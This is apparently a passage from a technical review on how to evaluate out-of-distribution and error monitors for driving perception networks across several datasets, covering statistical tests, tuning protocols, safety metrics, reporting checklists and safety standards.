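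Some road-anomaly datasets contain a few hundred images or fewer. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) lists 60 images for Road Anomaly, 275 test images for Fishyscapes Lost & Found and 327 for the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. For 57 detections out of 60, the Wilson interval is 86% to 98%. FPR95 is especially sensitive to a few difficult images in a set this small. If researchers score whole images, the monitor can miss three of the 60 and still catch 95%, so the threshold depends on the fourth-lowest OOD score.

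Sampling error usually can't explain large gaps. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested the effect of its small size (655 images) by drawing 1,000 random subsets of that size from each of the other OOD datasets. The share of OOD images that a detector accepted had a standard deviation of 1.39 to 1.80 percentage points between subsets, compared with a spread of 12.7 to 16.4 points between datasets. The images were not from driving. Because the networks were already trained, the test measured only the chance variation in which images a dataset contains.

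Measuring the rate of rare false alarms takes much more data. Xiong and colleagues point out that the 50 minutes of driving in the nuScenes validation set can't establish a rate such as one false alarm per hour. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in that time, its true rate could be as high as 3.6 per hour at 95% confidence, assuming that alarms occur independently.

### Resampling whole drives

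The Wilson interval suits simple proportions. For other metrics, such as AUROC, researchers can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data. To allow for correlated frames, they resample whole drives:

1. From a test set of 20 drives, draw 20 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some drives will appear several times and others not at all.
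2. Compute the AUROC on all frames of the drawn drives.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Xiong and colleagues resampled the 150 scenes in the nuScenes validation set 2,000 times. With one planning network, RiskMonitor-T had an AUROC of 82.4% and an interval from 77.7% to 86.4%. They also tested it in a simulator on 28,025 samples from only 14 scenes. The AUROC there was 77.6%, with an interval from 62.5% to 87.7%. That interval is 25 points wide, despite the large number of samples, because there were so few scenes.

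If a claim concerns new cities, researchers should resample cities instead of drives. Resampling three cities gives only ten possible combinations, and one draw in nine contains the same city three times. Three cities are too few to provide good evidence about a fourth, whatever the method of analysis. Resampling also leaves the trained network unchanged, so researchers still need to retrain it with new seeds to see how much results vary between training runs.

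### Comparing detectors on the same images

A paired comparison takes advantage of the fact that the same chance selection of images affects both detectors when they are tested on the same dataset. If detector A catches 95 of 100 independent OOD images and detector B catches 89, only the images that one catches and the other misses show which is better. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would divide these images at least as unevenly.

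| Overlap of the misses | Caught only by A | Caught only by B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B misses all five images that A misses, and six more | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| The detectors miss entirely different images | 11 | 5 | 0.21 |

Both rows have the same detection rates, but only the first is significant evidence that A is better. Readers can't see this difference when a paper reports only the two rates.

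Researchers can compute the difference in AUROC between two detectors on each resample of drives. On another planning network, Xiong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 87.3% for RiskMonitor-T, with an interval from 83.7% to 90.4%, and 90.3% for RiskMonitor-G, with an interval from 87.3% to 92.8%. The paired difference was 3.0 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.1, so RiskMonitor-G was significantly better on these scenes even though the two detectors' intervals overlap.

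### What four datasets can establish

In a test of whether one detector tends to be better than another on datasets in general, each dataset counts as one observation, however many images it contains. Adding more drives to a dataset only helps show which detector is better on that dataset.

Researchers often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare two detectors across datasets. They compute the difference between the detectors on each dataset, rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and add up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If neither detector tends to be better, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The table shows the results of the test for the monitor's AUC in the four-dataset study, averaging the two evaluation sets for KITTI-360 and for BDD100K.

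| Dataset | PSPNet | DeepLab-ResNet | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.01 | 1 |
| KITTI-360 | 0.765 | 0.795 | +0.03 | 2 |
| A2D2 | 0.64 | 0.69 | +0.05 | 3 |
| BDD100K | 0.62 | 0.71 | +0.09 | 4 |

The negative ranks add up to 1 and the positive ones to 9. Four differences can have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs, and four of these are at least as one-sided, so the p-value is 4/16 = 0.25. Even if DeepLab-ResNet had scored better on all four datasets, the p-value would have been 2/16 = 0.125. This two-sided test therefore can't reach the usual 5% level with four datasets, however large the differences are. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five datasets and 0.031 with six.

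Comparing more detectors requires more datasets, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. When a detector is compared with 16 others, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 16, so the Wilcoxon test needs at least ten datasets to find a significant difference. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) compared its detector with 16 others on 47 tabular datasets, using five seeds for each. After a Friedman test, which ranks all the detectors on each dataset, it found a significant advantage over all 16. Even with 47 datasets, the largest corrected p-value was 0.034. The driving evaluations described so far all use far fewer separate datasets.

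Counting variations of the same dataset separately doesn't solve this. Guérin and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon test to 54 scenarios that came from only three in-distribution datasets. The test treats the scenarios as independent, so its p-values are probably too low. In one experiment, they fitted the outside-the-box monitor without the training images that the network had misclassified. The p-value for the improvement in recall was 0.0000000026, although average recall rose only from 0.75 to 0.77.

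## How should an evaluation on several datasets be reported so that others can repeat it?

Other researchers can repeat an evaluation if its authors fix the network, detector and threshold before the test, publish every choice that can change the score, and report each dataset separately. Even a choice that looks trivial, such as whether void pixels count, can change the score for the same network and images.

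### The procedure

The order of the steps matters because researchers who have already seen the results can choose a claim to fit them. Suppose a useless monitor has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developers test it in ten independent driving conditions and then claim success in any that it passed, they have about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass.

1. State the claim and the driving conditions it covers. An example is "By day and in dry weather, on city streets in Germany and the United States, the monitor flags at most 10% of the images that the network segments well." The claim should include a tolerance, so that everyone knows beforehand whether 11% would refute it.
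2. Fix the network, the detector and the threshold. Researchers should save the network's weights, write down the threshold, and change neither after seeing the test images. They can report a recalibrated threshold too, but as a separate result.
3. Choose datasets that differ in one known respect where possible. Public datasets usually differ in camera, place and labels at once. A manufacturer can isolate the camera by mounting an old and a new one on the same car, so that both record the same streets at the same moment.
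4. Publish the class mapping, including the labels that have no counterpart and the rule for void pixels.
5. Test on datasets that nobody used for tuning. Tuning includes choosing the detector, the image size and the moment to stop training, as well as setting the threshold.
6. Report each dataset separately, the worst one included. If the false-alarm rates on four datasets are 4%, 5%, 6% and 45%, the average is 15%, which is far from the rate on any of them.

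A claim should state the conditions it covers. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers can make safety claims only for a defined operational design domain. If a monitor fails at night, the failure refutes a claim that mentions no time of day, but not one limited to daylight.

### OD-test

If researchers tune a detector on the same dataset pair that they use to test it, it may learn only what separates those two datasets. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, add a third dataset. Their procedure, OD-test, works as follows:

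1. Train the detector, or the network it relies on, on the training images of the familiar dataset.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate the familiar validation images from one outlier dataset.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy on the familiar test images and a different outlier dataset.
4. Repeat this for every combination of outlier datasets and average the results.

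Familiar images and outliers count equally, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researchers used small images of digits, clothes, animals and everyday objects, none from driving. For each method, they compared the results on 46 dataset pairs with those on 308 combinations of three datasets.

The clearest failure was a network trained directly to tell the familiar dataset from one outlier dataset. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. The methods that could adapt most closely to the tuning outliers generally lost the most accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. Tajwar and colleagues later found that tuning on the test pair could also reverse the ranking of two detectors.

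A detector whose threshold comes only from familiar images, such as a conformal monitor, needs no outlier dataset for tuning. Researchers can then test it on each outlier dataset.

### Rotating over driving datasets

OD-test treats every image from another dataset as an outlier, so a monitor could score perfectly by flagging every ordinary street in BDD100K. To suit driving, the test needs images of unknown objects, which the monitor should flag, and images of ordinary streets from other places, which it should usually accept.

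Suppose researchers have three datasets of unknown objects and a network trained on Cityscapes. They set the threshold on ordinary Cityscapes images and one of the three datasets, then test on the other two and on ordinary BDD100K images. The table gives invented results, and its middle columns show the share of unknown objects caught.

| Unknown objects used to set the threshold | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes | Ordinary BDD100K images flagged |
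|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | – | 55% | 78% | 12% |
| RoadAnomaly | 93% | – | 90% | 38% |
| Fishyscapes | 84% | 61% | – | 17% |

The six detection rates average 77%, but an engineer who set the threshold on RoadObstacle would detect only 55% of the objects in RoadAnomaly. Setting it on RoadAnomaly gives the highest detection rates but also by far the most alarms on ordinary streets. An engineer therefore needs the whole table rather than the average that OD-test would report.

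The datasets used for tuning and testing also have to come from different sources. Fishyscapes Lost & Found and LostAndFound-NoKnown both draw on the LostAndFound dataset, so tuning on one and testing on the other would be a weak test.

Researchers can rotate the datasets of ordinary images in the same way, training the network on one driving dataset, setting the threshold on ordinary images from a second, and measuring false alarms on a third. Four driving datasets allow 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. This would provide the missing test of whether a threshold set on one real driving dataset keeps its false-alarm rate on another.

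The network may segment some of the flagged BDD100K images badly, in which case the alarms are justified. A count of flagged images can't show this, so the evaluation also needs to measure how useful the alarms are.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three metrics for this purpose. They give each outcome a safety score S, which is higher for safer outcomes, and a mission score M, which is higher when the vehicle makes progress. With f for the network, m for the monitor and f* for a perfect network, the metrics over n test inputs are

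safety gain = (1/n) Σ [S(f, m) − S(f)]

residual hazard = (1/n) Σ [S(f*) − S(f, m)]

availability cost = (1/n) Σ [M(f) − M(f, m)]

Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and residual hazard is what remains. Together they equal the hazard of the network without a monitor. Availability cost is the progress the vehicle loses because of alarms.

In the simplest scoring, S is 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 if the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. The table shows these scores for an invented monitor on two datasets of 1,000 images.

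| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Network errors | 100 | 400 |
| Errors flagged | 80 (80%) | 240 (60%) |
| Correct predictions flagged | 90 of 900 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Safety gain | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Residual hazard | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Availability cost | 0.09 | 0.06 |

On the second dataset, the safety gain triples even though the monitor catches a smaller share of the errors, because the network makes four times as many. The availability cost falls, although the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. A report that gave only safety gain and availability cost would make the result on the second dataset look like a success, even though the residual hazard is eight times as high. Researchers should therefore publish all three metrics together with the network's error rate.

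The scores can also reflect how serious an error is. Guerin and colleagues note that misreading a 30 speed limit as 20 is less severe than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit. For example, the safety score could be 0.9 when the first error is missed and 0 when the second is missed.

### Scoring accidents instead of errors

The choice of scores can reverse the conclusion about a monitor. Guerin and colleagues used CARLA to simulate a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian-detection network. They ran one scene 53 times, with a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars and image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly.

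| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time in motion | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside when it was scored on detection errors. When scored on accidents, it prevented only half of them and reduced the time in motion by 80 percentage points, a larger downside that arose because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A false alarm at frame 44 of 220 affects one image when detection errors are scored, but when accidents are scored it can stop the car for the remaining 176 frames, or 80% of the run.

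The accident figures are uncertain. In 53 runs, they correspond to about eight accidents without the monitor and four with it. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the share of accidents prevented would be about 22% to 78%. All the runs used the same scene, so they provide little evidence about other streets. The researchers also assumed that the car could stop from one frame to the next, which favours the monitor.

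A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor checked emergency landing sites for a drone. Its safety gain was 0.805 when they scored each proposed site and 0.108 when they scored the site finally chosen, partly because rejecting a safe site could leave the drone with nowhere better to land. Similarly, a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm may cause a collision.

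Recorded datasets don't show what would have happened if the car had braked. A practical compromise is to measure errors on recorded images from several datasets, measure accidents in simulation, and publish both sets of results.

### Why a report must print its formulas

The name of a metric doesn't always identify the calculation. Ramakrishna and colleagues' 2021 paper on the β-variational autoencoder gives precision as TP/(TP + FN) and recall as TP/(TP + FP), where TP is the number of OOD images flagged, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. The two formulas are swapped compared with the usual definitions, although the paper describes both metrics in words the usual way.

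Suppose a test contains 100 OOD images, and a monitor raises 200 alarms, of which 80 are correct.

| | Usual formula | Formula as printed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80/200 = 40% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Recall | 80/100 = 80% | 80/200 = 40% |
| F1 score | 53% | 53% |

The F1 score is the same under either formula, but the paper also reports precision and recall separately, including a precision of 46% on the unfamiliar road. This would mean that more than half of the alarms were false if the paper used the usual definition, or that the monitor missed more than half of the OOD images if it used the printed formula. An engineer might raise the threshold in the first case and lower it in the second. The paper links to its source code, which may show which formula was used.

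A formula can also help readers catch a mistake in the text. At one point, Guerin and colleagues describe availability cost and residual hazard as complementary, but the equation that follows correctly adds safety gain and residual hazard. Researchers should therefore print the formula, explain it in words and publish the raw counts. From the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed OOD inputs and correctly accepted inputs, readers can calculate precision, recall and the false-alarm rate without relying on the metrics' names.

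### What to report

The table lists what another team needs to repeat the evaluation. The last column applies this list to the four-dataset study by Henriksson and colleagues, in which a monitor that kept nearly all pixels on Cityscapes kept almost none on BDD100K.

| Item | What to report | In the four-dataset study |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and conditions | Limits, tolerance, weather, time of day, road type | Partly: limits on risk and pixel coverage, but no weather or time of day |
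| Dataset version and split | Version number and a list of image identifiers | Partly: image counts, but no list of the BDD100K images used |
| Sensors | Camera, lens, mounting, image size and any resizing | Partly: original image sizes only |
| Places | Cities or coordinates for each split | Mostly: 34 German cities, one Swiss city, three US states and eight Israeli districts, though not all by name |
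| Class counts | Number of examples of each class in each dataset | Missing: only the number of classes |
| Class mapping | A full table, with labels that have no counterpart | Missing: the authors say only that they changed names |
| Void pixels | Whether each metric counts or ignores them | Unclear: two definitions of coverage |
| Network and seeds | Weight files, training data and every seed | Partly: three named pre-trained networks, no seeds |
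| Threshold source | The data, rule and final value | Partly: 60 thresholds from each test image's own distances |
| Metric formulas | Every formula, and how it averages over images and classes | Partly: distance and risk, but no full definition of AUC |
| Intervals | Method, and whether it resamples frames, drives or cities | Missing |
| Code | An archived version, with the exact settings | Partly: a link without a version number |

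Because the list of BDD100K images is missing, another team would have to repeat the original search for each image's location and might end up with different images. A text file with the 3,643 identifiers would solve this.

The thresholds are also harder to reproduce than they appear, because the study describes them in two ways. In the algorithm they run from 0 to 1, while in the text they run from the smallest to the largest distance in each image. The two descriptions agree if the authors rescaled the distances for each image, but they don't mention doing so. Coverage depends on how the networks handle cases where no class has a majority. They give no prediction in these cases, so coverage can be below 100% before the monitor rejects anything. A team whose networks always chose the most probable class would start from a different coverage.

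Small errors are easier to find when researchers publish their results as a data file. For DeepLab-ResNet on the American images, the study gives an IoU of 57.45% in its table and 57.31% in its text. The second number is also the result for the Israeli images, so it is probably a copying error. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion, but readers can't confirm the right value without rerunning the test.

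The paper should state the choices that affect what a result means, even if the linked code also contains them, because code can change after publication and few readers will run it.

### What the safety standards ask for

Three standards are especially relevant to driving monitors. They call for evidence from the manufacturer and an argument that it is sufficient, but none appears to prescribe an AUROC or a list of datasets.

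ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a working camera and network miss a pedestrian in fog. Manufacturers who follow it look for hazardous scenarios, including ones they didn't foresee, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards once the cars are in use. According to Henriksson and colleagues, it was developed partly because most methods in the older standard ISO 26262 were not applicable or useful for neural networks. Testing on several datasets is one way to look for unforeseen scenarios, although it can't show that none remain.

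ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific about data. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it sets out a lifecycle in which developers write requirements for a dataset, design and build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it while the system is in use. Developers derive the requirements from a list of properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. For example, a dataset without night images is incomplete if the car is meant to drive at night.

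The specification distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate verification with a requirement for at least 10,000 annotated images. A dataset with 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated. This check is easy to repeat, but it doesn't show that a monitor trained or tested on those images works. A numerical limit on false alarms for each test dataset would be just as easy to check and would give more information about the monitor.

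Abbaspour and colleagues also recommend monitoring for data shifts during operation, with OOD detectors as one of several methods. This is part of their own framework, so it isn't evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 requires an OOD detector.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on the safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence linked by a structured chain of arguments. The standard calls for indicators that show during operation whether the safety case's claims still hold. The false-alarm rate in each city could be one of them. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for a monitor, so the manufacturer has to justify its own.

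Hodge and colleagues recommend that testers independent of the developers verify the model before deployment, and that the deployment plan specify how to respond to the monitor's alerts. Without such a plan, nobody can estimate how much the alarms would reduce the car's availability, because that depends on whether an alarm makes the car slow down, stop or switch to another sensor.

### What the procedure costs

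Much of the reporting table takes little work to fill in, since researchers already have the seeds, image lists and formulas. Training and tuning are the slow parts. If a team trains a network on each of four datasets with five seeds, it will have 20 networks. The six evaluation sets of the four-dataset study contain 106,700 images, so running all 20 networks on them takes about 2.1 million passes. At five images a second, this would take one graphics processor about five days. Training the 20 networks would probably take much longer.

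Tuning a detector can take as long as testing it. Ramakrishna and colleagues took 837 minutes to choose their detector's settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. A grid search, which tries every combination, took 10,925 minutes and found the same settings. Repeating the search on four datasets of similar size would take a little over two days with Bayesian optimisation and a month with grid search. Shafaei and colleagues ran over 10,000 experiments for OD-test, which was feasible partly because their images were small.

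A team with less computing power can still do most of this. It can take one existing network, save the detector's scores for every test image, and then try every combination of tuning and test datasets on the saved scores. This requires no retraining and would reveal a threshold that works on only one dataset. The results would apply only to that trained network. If the team has to reduce the evaluation further, testing fewer detectors does less harm than tuning on the test data, which can make every reported score too high.

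Faster computers don't reduce the work of mapping classes between two datasets, because someone has to compare the labelling rules and inspect sample images. But once a team publishes a mapping, others can reuse or correct it.

### Do public datasets represent a manufacturer's own roads?

A manufacturer may reasonably object that results on public datasets, good or bad, are weak evidence of how a detector will perform in its cars. Guerin and colleagues require test data that represent the vehicle's own operating domain. Abbaspour and colleagues rate well-known datasets against the properties in ISO/PAS 8800 and find that KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset address completeness and representativeness only partially or implicitly. The scenes in nuScenes, for instance, come from Boston and Singapore, so the dataset can't test some of the conditions that a lorry with a high-mounted camera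 will meet on Scandinavian motorways in winter.

Public datasets are more useful for refuting a general claim than for confirming a specific one. If a developer claims that a monitor works with any front camera, a jump in false alarms on one public dataset refutes the claim. If a manufacturer claims only that the monitor works with its own camera in Germany, the same jump on BDD100K may be irrelevant to that claim, but it is still a reason to repeat the test before changing the camera or selling the car elsewhere.

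Private data can represent the manufacturer's vehicles and roads well, but outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether the developers tuned the monitor on the same images. One solution is to evaluate the same fixed monitor on public and private data. Other teams can then reproduce the calculation and compare detectors on the public data, while independent testers measure the alarm rates on private recordings that the developers haven't seen. The manufacturer can publish the completed reporting table and the raw counts for the private data without releasing the images.

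The manufacturer also has to show that its private test set represents its customers' driving. A million frames from the routes of a few test drivers may cover fewer conditions than a small public dataset, and customers may drive at other times and on other roads. The manufacturer should therefore compare the test set with records of where, when and in what weather its cars are driven. If 20% of that driving takes place at night but only 2% of the test images were taken at night, the overall false-alarm rate will mostly reflect daytime driving. A separate false-alarm rate for night would show any difference, provided that the night images come from enough separate drives to give a useful confidence interval.
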